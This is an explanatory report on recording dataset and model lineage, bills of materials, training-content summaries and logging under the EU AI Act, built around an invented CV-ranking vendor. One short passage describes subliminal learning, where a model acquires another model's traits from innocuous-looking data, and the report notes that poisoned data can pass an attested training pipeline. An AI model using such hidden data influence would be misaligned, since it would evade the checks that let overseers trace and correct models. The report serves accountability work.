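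Mixing can give a small source a lot of influence. Suppose a training set holds 900,000 CVs from large employers and 20,000 from small ones, and the vendor wants small employers to make up 20% of the CVs used in training. Each small-employer CV is then used about 11 times as often as each large-employer CV. Someone who only counted the files would find that about 2% came from small employers and conclude that they hardly mattered.

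Companies that do not record these things as they happen may need a great deal of work to catch up later. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) cites a leaked Facebook memo, which estimated that comprehensively tracking the company's internal use of personal data would take five years and hundreds of person-years of coding. Most AI vendors have smaller data systems, but they also face the problem of reconstructing decisions that nobody wrote down.

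### The PROV model

Lineage records from different companies can be combined only if they share a structure. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published the most widely used one, PROV, in 2013. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing in a particular state, such as a data file. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a filtering run. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity.

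A PROV record of one filtering step in the CV case would contain these statements:

- The filtering run used the raw CV file (an entity with its own hash).
- The run generated the filtered file, which derives from the raw file.
- An engineer was responsible for the run and acted on behalf of the vendor.
- The run followed a plan, namely the written rule for dropping CVs.

A changed file counts as a new entity, so each version has its own entry in the record. A checker who starts from the finished training set can follow the links back to the employers that supplied the CVs. If an employer turns out to have had no right to share its applicants' CVs, the vendor can follow the links forwards to every dataset and model derived from those CVs.

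PROV is deliberately general, and researchers have built more specialised vocabularies for machine learning on top of it. Kalokyri and colleagues combined PROV with tools that track versions of code and data, and used the combination while developing a model that outlines lesions on prostate scans, with data from over 14,300 patients. They showed that software can collect much of the record during development, but did not test whether an outside checker could use that record to find a fault.

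PROV also specifies the form of a record but doesn't guarantee that the record is informative. The four statements above would be valid even if the engineer's rule was unfair and nobody had counted whom it affected.

### What a filter can hide

Suppose the vendor starts with 1,000,000 CVs and decides to drop those with gaps in employment, because it wants complete work histories. The filter removes 80,000. Women wrote 450,000 of all the CVs and 48,000 of those dropped:

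| | All CVs | Dropped | Share dropped | Kept | Share of kept CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 450,000 | 48,000 | 10.7% | 402,000 | 43.7% |
| Men | 550,000 | 32,000 | 5.8% | 518,000 | 56.3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 8.0% | 920,000 | 100% |

A woman's CV was 1.8 times as likely to be removed as a man's. Someone who receives only the finished dataset sees that women wrote 43.7% of the CVs, but cannot tell that the share was 45% before the removals. Even if they knew, a drop of 1.3 percentage points would hardly attract attention.

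The finished dataset also contains no CVs with employment gaps, which is a more serious problem. If the vendor takes its test set from the same 920,000 CVs, that set won't contain any either. The software could then pass every test and still do a bad job of ranking applicants with career breaks, such as someone who took two years off to raise a child.

A checker can find the problem in the lineage record if the record is detailed enough. If an entry gives only the totals, 1,000,000 CVs in and 920,000 out, the 8% loss looks like routine cleaning. The record must either state how many CVs were dropped from each group or identify the dropped CVs so that a checker with access to the raw file can count them by group. Many CVs don't state the writer's sex, so the vendor might have to estimate it from first names and accept some errors.

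A checker who sees the unequal loss in the record can ask the engineer what caused it, and can test the finished system by comparing its scores for CVs that are identical except for a career break. The loss alone does not prove that the system is unfair, because the dropped CVs may mostly have been files in which the software had misread the dates.

### Datasheets and what followed them

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a document answering a standard set of questions, much as electronic components come with datasheets. The questions cover why and how the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, what others should use it for, and who maintains it. One question asks whether the creators kept the raw data alongside the cleaned version. An honest answer would have helped with the CV filter, because the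 missing 80,000 can be examined only if someone kept them.

Datasheets influenced most later documentation, but they depend on people writing prose, often after the work is finished. Kalokyri and colleagues object that such documents are hard to compare across projects and that programs cannot read them. Newer formats address these problems. Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a form that software can load directly. The software-inventory standard SPDX gained a dataset profile the same year, with 18 fields, six of them mandatory. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the profile as covering the data's origin, collection, preprocessing, known biases and anonymisation. This allows a dataset to appear in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list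 of what went into a system.

Both formats describe a dataset as it stands. Tools such as OpenLineage instead record each processing step as it runs, and Data Version Control (DVC) links each version of a data file to the matching version of the code. These tools record hashes and parameters more reliably than an engineer would by hand, but a written explanation in the style of a datasheet is still needed for the reasons behind a decision, such as why the engineer thought that people with employment gaps made poor examples.

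### What audits of public datasets found

When datasets circulate without good records, a developer can follow the licence shown on the download page and still break the terms that the creator set. *The Data Provenance Initiative*, a 2023 audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly used for fine-tuning, back to their original creators and compared the creators' licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did show were wrong.

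A correct licence can also go out of date. In 2024 the same initiative examined the instructions for crawlers (programs that collect web pages) on 14,000 websites that had supplied text to large web datasets. Within about a year, website owners had closed off roughly 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Whether a developer had permission to collect a page therefore depends on when it was collected, so the collection record needs to include the date.

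The second audit concerned LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned web images, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse material. He selected suspicious links using the dataset's safety scores, then used PhotoDNA, a detection service, to compare the images with known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, whereas a SHA-256 hash would change completely. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

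LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B, withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups. This did not change the copies and models that others had already made. The owners of those copies and models could act only if they knew that LAION-5B had been used, and LAION published information to help them remove the same entries. LAION-5B consists of links, and the pictures behind them change or vanish, so two developers with identical lists may have trained on different images. To identify which images a model was trained on, a developer has to hash the downloaded images as well as the list.

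### Article 10 and the dataset standards

From December 2027, Article 10 of the AI Act (reproduced by Osborne Clarke with the July amendments) will require the CV vendor to follow data governance practices that suit its system's purpose. These practices must cover design choices, labelling, cleaning, the vendor's assumptions about what the data measure, the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. CVs were usually collected for an application to one particular job.

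Several of these requirements apply to the employment-gap filter. The vendor must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against them, and identify gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance. The datasets must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative", and the vendor must make them as complete and accurate as it can. A dataset without a single career break would be hard to defend as representative of job applicants. Article 10 also specifically addresses feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If employers hire the people whom the software ranks highly and the vendor trains the next version on those decisions, the training can reinforce an early bias.

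However, Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds and does not mention hashes, code versions or lineage, so a provider could try to comply with a well-written description of its practices. Article 17 goes somewhat further by requiring a documented quality management system with procedures for data operations, including acquisition, labelling, storage and filtering. It is less clear how far the vendor is responsible for the text the model supplier used to train its language model, because Article 10 does not mention general-purpose models. If the vendor's system involves no model training, the data rules apply only to the test sets.

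Checking for bias sometimes requires sensitive data. The vendor can count CVs by sex under the ordinary data protection rules, but ethnicity and health belong to the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly. The European Union act of July 2026 moved the exception for such data from Article 10 of the AI Act to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The act also extended the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, without requiring them to check for bias.

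These safeguards may prevent an auditor from repeating the count later. The provider must not pass the sensitive data to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It should therefore keep the totals for each group, the method and the hash of the file it tested, because these may be the only remaining evidence.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make "sufficiently representative" more precise. The main one is prEN 18284, which will provide metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the summary in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. James Davenport, who leads the responsible working group, outlined a draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). The draft covered a dataset from planning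 and raw data through labelling to release, maintenance and retirement, with a requirement area on keeping test data independent of training data in both meaning and wording. A companion draft dealt with measuring and reducing bias.

The group did not try to standardise the exception for sensitive data. Davenport explained that the exception is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and that the committee had little earlier work to draw on for terms such as "strictly necessary". He also asked for help with measures of bias, so the part of the standard most relevant to the CV filter was among the least settled.

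The dataset standard, prEN 18284, is still unfinished. The project began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN. The overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard as published in 2026, but not prEN 18284. To save time, the European bodies have allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a standard may be published with known weaknesses. Meanwhile, providers can use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series, in which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) specifies measures of data quality and *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes how to organise labelling.

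### The public summary of training content

Under a separate duty that already applies, suppliers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training (Article 53(1)(d)). The summary is a form of external transparency, but it also serves companies in the value chain. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission expects the summary to help downstream providers judge how diverse the data is and take measures against discrimination.

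The template covers all stages of training, from the first pass over large amounts of text to fine-tuning. The supplier must name large public datasets and describe other sources, including user data and text generated by other models. For data it collected from the web, it must identify its crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000. The supplier must also describe how it respected copyright restrictions and removed illegal content.

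The Commission left out other details to protect trade secrets. Suppliers choose among three very broad ranges for the size of each type of data, and they don't have to disclose the exact mix. They need to say little about licensed data and to name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future, which had proposed exact figures for size and composition, criticised the ranges. A completed template shows the CV vendor which websites contributed the most text, but not how much weight the supplier gave them or which filters it applied, so it would not reveal a filter like the one that removed the 80,000 CVs.

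At first, most large suppliers did not publish a summary. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched suppliers' websites, model pages and technical reports in January 2026. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled a public summary.

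The three researchers scored these documents on 242 points. For each point, they gave 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, and weighted the result by importance. They then averaged the scores into one figure for transparency, meaning clear and complete information, and another for usefulness, meaning whether readers could find, understand and act on it:

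| Model | Supplier | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data for training by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria scored high because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little information. One person scored each document and then reviewed the scores with a second person, which is a weaker check than two independent assessments. The evaluators had access only to the published documents, not the training data, so a supplier could have scored well by filling in every field with plausible falsehoods.

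Coverage improved once the Commission could impose fines. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by early August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By the beginning of December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI. It also listed 46 models for which the lab considered a summary mandatory but could not find one. The figure of 46 is a preliminary judgement. In August, for example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab acknowledged that Sol might not need its own if it was built on Luna without significant differences.

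The quality of the summaries has improved much less. Of the 64 the lab had graded by December, 11 received a B+ or better for usefulness, 26 a C or C+, and 27 a D+ or worse. The best grades went mainly to small or public projects such as Pleias and Apertus. All the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The lab treats the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a supplier can receive a low grade without having broken the law.

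Some of the omissions are serious. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no supplier had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for domains. Most suppliers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used, so nobody can look up whether a given page was in the data. Other summaries described filters with phrases such as "may use", which leaves unclear whether the supplier applied them to the model.

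The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model suppliers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can demand corrections and impose fines, but it will not check whether a supplier used particular works. The Commission only recommends that suppliers answer questions about whether a website was in the training data, so website owners who do not find their site in the summary depend on the supplier's willingness to answer.

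### Matching an output to training documents

When the training data is open, a checker can start from the other end and search it for the words that a model produced. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, does this for the institute's own OLMo models. It searches several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and typically returns results within seconds:

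1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longer and rarer ones, since a match for "on the other hand" reveals nothing.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation.

A user can then see, for instance, that a doubtful claim in an answer also appears on a particular web page. The developers warn against concluding that the page caused the answer. The same sentence may occur in thousands of documents, of which the tool displays only a few. The model might also have produced the sentence without any of those thousands of documents, by combining patterns from other text. A document that made the same claim in different words could have strongly influenced the answer, yet the tool would not find it.

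To establish that a document caused a model's answer, a developer would have to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changed. For a large model, this is usually far too expensive. Influence functions are a mathematical method for estimating the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared a theme with the output rather than its wording, so a search for identical text would miss them. The results are approximate, and the method requires access to both the model and its training data.

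Reading the retrieved documents may not reveal how they affect a model, because data can change a model's behaviour even when each item looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that training a model on number sequences written by another model that favoured owls made it favour owls too.

None of these tools would help the rejected applicant much. Her result is the number 62, which appears in millions of documents for unrelated reasons. The model supplier also keeps its training data closed, so an outsider would need other methods, such as statistical tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data or cryptographic proof of what the supplier trained on. The entry for the employment-gap filter would be a much better starting point for tracing the vendor's own ranking data.

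## How is a model's making recorded, and how does the record travel with the model?

The lineage record of the CV vendor's data ends with the hash of a finished training set. Training turns that set into a model, which is a file of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers what data the vendor used or which settings it chose, so a separate record has to connect the training set to the model. That record also has to follow the model when other companies adapt it, shrink it or sell access to it.

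### What a reproducible record of training contains

A training record is reproducible if another engineer with the same files could repeat the training and get a model that behaves the same way. Suppose the CV vendor trains a small ranking model, which turns the language model's answers about a CV into a score. Its record needs seven items:

| Item | What to record | What a gap in the record could hide |
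|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and supplier, and the hash if the vendor has the file | Which language model's answers the ranking model learned from |
| Code | Exact version of the training program and of every software library | A library update that changed how the program reads dates |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes over the data (epochs), random seed | That the result depends on a lucky seed |
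| Data versions | Hashes of the training, validation and test files | Whether the vendor trained on the CVs before or after it dropped those with employment gaps |
| Hardware | Type and number of processors, drivers | Why a repeat run gives slightly different scores |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the model saved during training, with times and hashes | Whether the vendor sells the last copy or an earlier one |
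| Evaluations | Test set, measures, results, and the checkpoint tested | Whether the advertised accuracy belongs to the model on sale |

Even with all seven items, a second training run rarely produces an identical file. Computers round results, so the order of operations matters. In a common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units that may finish in a different order each time, and the small differences add up during training. A checker can verify a filtering run by comparing hashes, but usually has to verify a training run by comparing test results and allowing for a small deviation.

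The record should also state how many versions the vendor trained. Kalokyri and colleagues keep only the final model's details, because storing those of every run would take too much space. This omission can make the model look better than it is. If a vendor trains 40 versions that are each right 80% of the time and tests them on 1,000 CVs, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so the best version would score nearly 83% if their errors were independent. A buyer who sees only that version's record cannot tell that luck raised its score.

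### Model cards and AI bills of materials

A model card is a short document for people to read that covers a model's intended use, its training and test data, its results for different groups, and known caveats. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The employer's purchasing manager could read one in ten minutes and learn that nobody has tested the CV software on applicants with career breaks.

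An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list that gives each model, dataset and program an identifier and records how they relate. If someone discovers malicious code in a program that converts CVs to text, a company with 200 products can search its bills for that program in seconds. If the company had only model cards, an employee would have to read all 200 and could miss products whose cards don't mention the converter.

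AI bills of materials and model cards overlap only partly. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that, at a large software company that tried out the SPDX fields, an AI bill of materials could supply 60% of the fields in existing model cards. For models that the company had obtained from others, web scraping and public interfaces could fill 40% of the fields. Newer tools automate more of the work. Pitloom, which SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) lists, extracts details directly from common types of model file. However, it can only copy what the file contains, so if a maker leaves out the base model, the tool cannot add it.

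Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, criticize model cards because their makers write them by hand and nobody verifies them. A bill of materials that the vendor fills in itself has the same problem, since being easier for a program to read does not make it more accurate.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI bills of materials, agreed on by cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries. The elements for each model include its version, producer, licence, hash, known limitations and lineage. The bill's author is listed separately from the model's producer, so a buyer can see whether the vendor described its own product or a third party reconstructed the list later. If the producer gives no version, the author should mark it as unknown rather than omit the field. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies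 Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that, according to the guidance, a bill is "not sufficient" for security by itself and should feed into vulnerability scanners.

### A sample entry for the CV-ranking model

The entry below is based on an example from the SPDX AI Working Group, which maintains the standard's AI fields. The values are invented, and the entry leaves out the file header and the details of who created it.

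```json
[
  {
    "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:cv-ranker-2.3",
    "name": "cv-ranker",
    "software_packageVersion": "2.3",
    "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
    "verifiedUsing": [
      { "type": "Hash", "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "9f2c..." }
    ],
    "ai_domain": [ "recruitment" ],
    "ai_informationAboutTraining": "Learned from past hiring decisions",
    "ai_hyperparameter": [
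      { "type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "epoch", "value": "20" }
    ],
    "ai_metric": [
      { "type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "accuracy", "value": "0.81" }
    ],
    "ai_limitation": "Not tested on applicants with career breaks"
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:example:cv-ranker-2.3",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": [ "urn:example:cv-training-set-7" ]
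  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:example:cv-ranker-2.3",
    "relationshipType": "dependsOn",
    "to": [ "urn:example:supplier-language-model" ]
  }
]
```

The first block describes the model. The two relationships connect it to the training set, which has its own entry in the dataset profile, and to the language model. A complete entry would also need two licence relationships, which SPDX's *AI* profile requires for every model. One gives the licence that the maker declared, and the other gives the licence that the author of the bill concluded applies.

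The working group considered 103 candidate fields, chose 20 for models and made only five of those mandatory, because it put wide adoption ahead of completeness. The vendor could therefore omit the limitation about career breaks and still have a valid entry. The group also postponed the fields for configuration and deployment, where the employer's cut-off of 65 would belong, until version 3.1.

Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the fields could represent 13 of 14 items required by Articles 49 and 60 of the AI Act, which deal with registering high-risk systems and tests in an EU database. The result does not show that a bill of materials could replace the much longer Annex IV file.

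The standard is still changing. A candidate for version 3.1 appeared in January 2026, but by mid-October the project had not announced a final release. ISO, the international standards body, lists version 3.0 as a draft that will replace the 2021 edition, which has no AI fields. CycloneDX, the main rival format, also covers AI models, so the vendor and its customers may need to convert between the two.

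### AIBoMGen: a bill signed during training

Vandendriessche and colleagues tried to solve the problem of self-declaration by having the training platform write the bill. Their prototype, AIBoMGen, works as follows:

1. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings through a restricted interface. The engineer cannot run any other code on the training machines.
2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files into an isolated software environment.
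3. The worker runs a fixed training program and records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
4. It calculates SHA-256 hashes of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the trained model and the test results.
5. It puts these hashes into an attestation, a signed statement that a given step took place on given inputs. The attestation uses in-toto, an existing format for securing software supply chains.
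6. It generates the bill of materials in the CycloneDX format, signs it and stores everything where users can read but not change it.

A customer can upload the bill to the platform, which checks the signatures and the attestation. The customer can then submit a model file to check whether its hash matches the recorded one. The platform thus provides an independent check on the vendor's training, provided that the vendor does not run the platform. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

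They measured how much time and storage the bill adds. On a computer with one graphics card, they trained models for between 5 and 100 epochs. Training time rose from 13 to 231 seconds, while generating the bill always took about 0.4 seconds, or 3% of the total for the shortest jobs and 0.2% for the longest. The bills were also small compared with the datasets and models. These jobs were tiny, and hashing the hundreds of gigabytes behind a large language model would take minutes, but that is still very little compared with weeks of training.

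The researchers report that AIBoMGen reliably detects changes to all files, but they base this on an analysis of possible attacks and countermeasures rather than a count of how many altered files it caught. The claim is plausible for files altered after training, since any change produces a different hash. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still steal the signing key or break out of the isolated environment, and that the platform accepts biased or poisoned data if the format is valid.

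This security makes AIBoMGen less flexible. It runs only approved TensorFlow programs for classification and regression on tables and images. The vendor's small ranking model might fit these limits, but the language model would not.

The bill also covers only the training step. The vendor removed the 80,000 CVs with employment gaps before training, so AIBoMGen would correctly certify the hash of the filtered file, but the bill would not show that any CVs were missing. It also would not show which model processed the applicant's CV when the employer submitted it a year later. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking several bills into a full lineage chain to future work.

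### The AI Model Passport: a longer record without a witness

The AI Model Passport, which Kalokyri and colleagues built for medical imaging, covers many more steps. Its software, AIPassport, records how a prostate scan contributes to a model that outlines lesions. The record names the hospital that collected the scan and the program that removed the patient's identity before the scan went into a data repository. A radiologist or an AI tool then outlines the lesion. If an AI tool with its own passport does this, the record links to that passport, so others can trace an error in the tool's outlines into the new model.

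An administrator then groups the cases into a dataset with a permanent identifier and a standard description, which AIPassport copies into the model's record when a developer gets access. The developer lists each stage of the work, such as converting the scans to another format, in a configuration file. As the stages run, the software stores a checksum, a short code similar to a hash, for every script, input and output. During training, it also logs the settings, the software used and the test results. One test result is the Dice coefficient, which measures how closely the model's outline matches the expert's. It equals twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas, so two outlines that each cover 100 pixels and share 80 score 0.8.

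Before release, the developer must state the model's purpose, licence, owner and potential threats, such as bias or misuse. Software can't infer these from the files. A website then presents the record in readable form, so both people and software can use the same data.

AIPassport lets developers use their own scripts and several frameworks, which AIBoMGen does not allow. But developers run the recording software themselves, and no separate platform monitors their work. AIPassport's checksums are also weaker than AIBoMGen's because they use MD5, an older method. MD5 can catch accidental changes, but a dishonest developer could create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same checksum.

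Unlike the AIBoMGen researchers, Kalokyri and colleagues did not measure how much time their record-keeping takes. Their software doesn't yet record how a model performs in use, or support training across several hospitals without moving patient data. They call it open source, but when they published, only members of their project could access the code.

### How derivation breaks lineage

Few companies train a large model from scratch. Most start from someone else's, and the usual ways of doing so leave different traces.

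Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, the parent, on new data. It changes the model's numbers, so the new file's hash is unrelated to the old one, even if the two models behave almost identically. The fine-tuner must therefore record the parent's hash. Some fine-tuners leave the parent file untouched and store their changes in a small additional file, called an adapter. A checker can then compare the parent file with its published hash, until somebody combines the two files.

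Merging combines the numbers of two or more models, for instance by taking 60% of each value from one and 40% from the other. The result has several parents, so its lineage is a branching tree instead of a line. Merging needs no training data, so a "training data" field filled in correctly for this step would be empty, even though the data behind every parent shaped the merged model. The parents' licences also accumulate. If one parent forbids commercial use, whoever writes the bill of materials has to work out what that means for the merged model.

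Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, often by storing each number less precisely. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, and people often circulate it under the same name, but the original's test results no longer strictly apply. A small rounding error could move an applicant's score from 65 to 64. A checker can repeat simple forms of compression with the same tool and compare the hashes.

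Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are not copied, and the two models can have entirely different designs, so the student's file may contain nothing that points to the teacher. Only the data record can show the connection, by stating which model wrote the training text. The student's maker may prefer to leave this out, because some suppliers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The connection can matter because a student may pick up its teacher's traits. In the *Subliminal Learning* experiments, the preference for owls passed from teacher to student only when the two shared the same or a closely matched base model. Anyone assessing that risk therefore needs to know which models the teacher and student were each built from.

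The G7 elements include the predecessors that a maker used for fine-tuning or distillation. SPDX's *RelationshipType* list for version 3.0 includes "trainedOn", "testedOn" and "descendantOf", but no type specific to fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. A compressed copy and a heavily retrained model can therefore both appear as descendants. The explanation goes into a free-text field that, according to SPDX's *informationAboutTraining*, covers techniques such as fine-tuning. A program cannot reliably search this text for every compressed copy of a faulty model. Version 3.1 may help, since the candidate raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and adds information on provenance, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026).

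### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

No format helps if the maker does not name the base model. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on another company's model. A user who inspected the program's traffic found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. As TechCrunch reported that month, Cursor then confirmed that it had started from an open model, and one of its founders admitted that it should have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement.

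Outsiders discovered the omission because somebody had left an informative label in the software. If the identifier had been "composer-2", they would have had to infer the model's ancestry from its behaviour, which is harder and less certain.

Cursor estimated that Moonshot's base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much as Moonshot's, far above the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines. On these figures, Cursor would count in the EU as the provider of a new general-purpose model, if Composer 2 is general enough to be one. A provider that signs the Code of Practice must name the earlier model in its documentation form, but the form goes to authorities and downstream providers, so ordinary users might still not learn which model was used.

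### When a hosted model changes under the same name

The CV vendor's own ranking model can start giving different scores even if its record is perfect, because the supplier can change the language model it relies on. The vendor never receives the language model's file. It sends requests to a name, such as "supplier-language-model", and the supplier decides which model handles them.

Suppose the ranking model learned that a CV the language model rates 7 out of 10 usually belongs to someone employers hire. The supplier then installs a stricter version of the language model, which gives the same CV a 6, and the applicant's score falls from 65 to 62. The ranking model's hash and the vendor's bill of materials are unchanged, but the bill now describes a combination of models that nobody has tested.

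Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same programming tasks and checked whether the answers would run without editing. The share that would run fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, so the fall does not show that the model had become worse at programming. A person would ignore these marks, but a program that expected only code would fail. Even a harmless change can therefore break a product built on the model. The CV software, for example, would fail if it expected a bare number and received a sentence.

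Some suppliers offer dated version names that always refer to the same model. The vendor should use one and record it in the bill, although suppliers eventually retire old versions and the vendor then has to test the replacement. If only a general name is available, the vendor can send the same CVs every day and check whether the answers change. This might reveal a switch, but not what the supplier altered or why. The G7 elements include the date of the system's latest update, including model updates, which the vendor can fill in correctly only if the supplier announces them.

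## What must be logged to reconstruct a single output?

To find out which version of the language model processed the applicant's CV, and what text it received, a checker needs a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did while running. The vendor's bill of materials only describes the CV software as the vendor built it. If the log is detailed enough, the checker can reconstruct the applicant's score of 62 step by step and find out what would have changed it.

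### What EU law requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The vendor must build in this capability, and it must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, events the vendor needs to monitor the system after sale, and events the employer needs to monitor it in use.

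Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For software that screens CVs, the vendor decides which events are relevant. A log containing only times and scores would be unlikely to reveal a substantial modification, but the article does not specify whether the vendor must also keep the text of each CV.

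Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26(6), in the AI Act Service Desk text, sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Like the vendor's other duties, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring software, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

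Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. Most of the duty therefore falls on the vendor if the CV software runs on the vendor's computers, or on the employer if the employer installs it. The model supplier's computers hold the best evidence of which model version handled a request, but these articles require the supplier to keep it only if the supplier is also the provider or deployer of the high-risk system. Otherwise, the vendor would have to secure that evidence in its written agreement with the supplier.

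The six-month minimum is short compared with the ten years the vendor must keep its technical documentation. An authority investigating in 2030 might be able to read how the vendor tested CV conversion in 2027, but find no trace of any CV the software converted. A fault that affects only people with career breaks may also take longer than six months to notice, because someone has to see a pattern across many applications.

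*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of Article 12, but cannot show that effective human oversight was possible if its entries lack the information needed to settle the question at issue. A recruiter who sees only 4,000 timestamps and scores has no basis for deciding whether one of the scores is wrong.

### The draft logging standards

Two unfinished standards will give vendors more detailed instructions. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its public enquiry.

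The enquiry on the European draft opened on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date in CEN's listing for *prEN 18229-1*. The listing gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, six months before the duties for hiring software begin. The Commission must then review the text before it can give a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Vendors will probably have to design their logs before they know the final wording.

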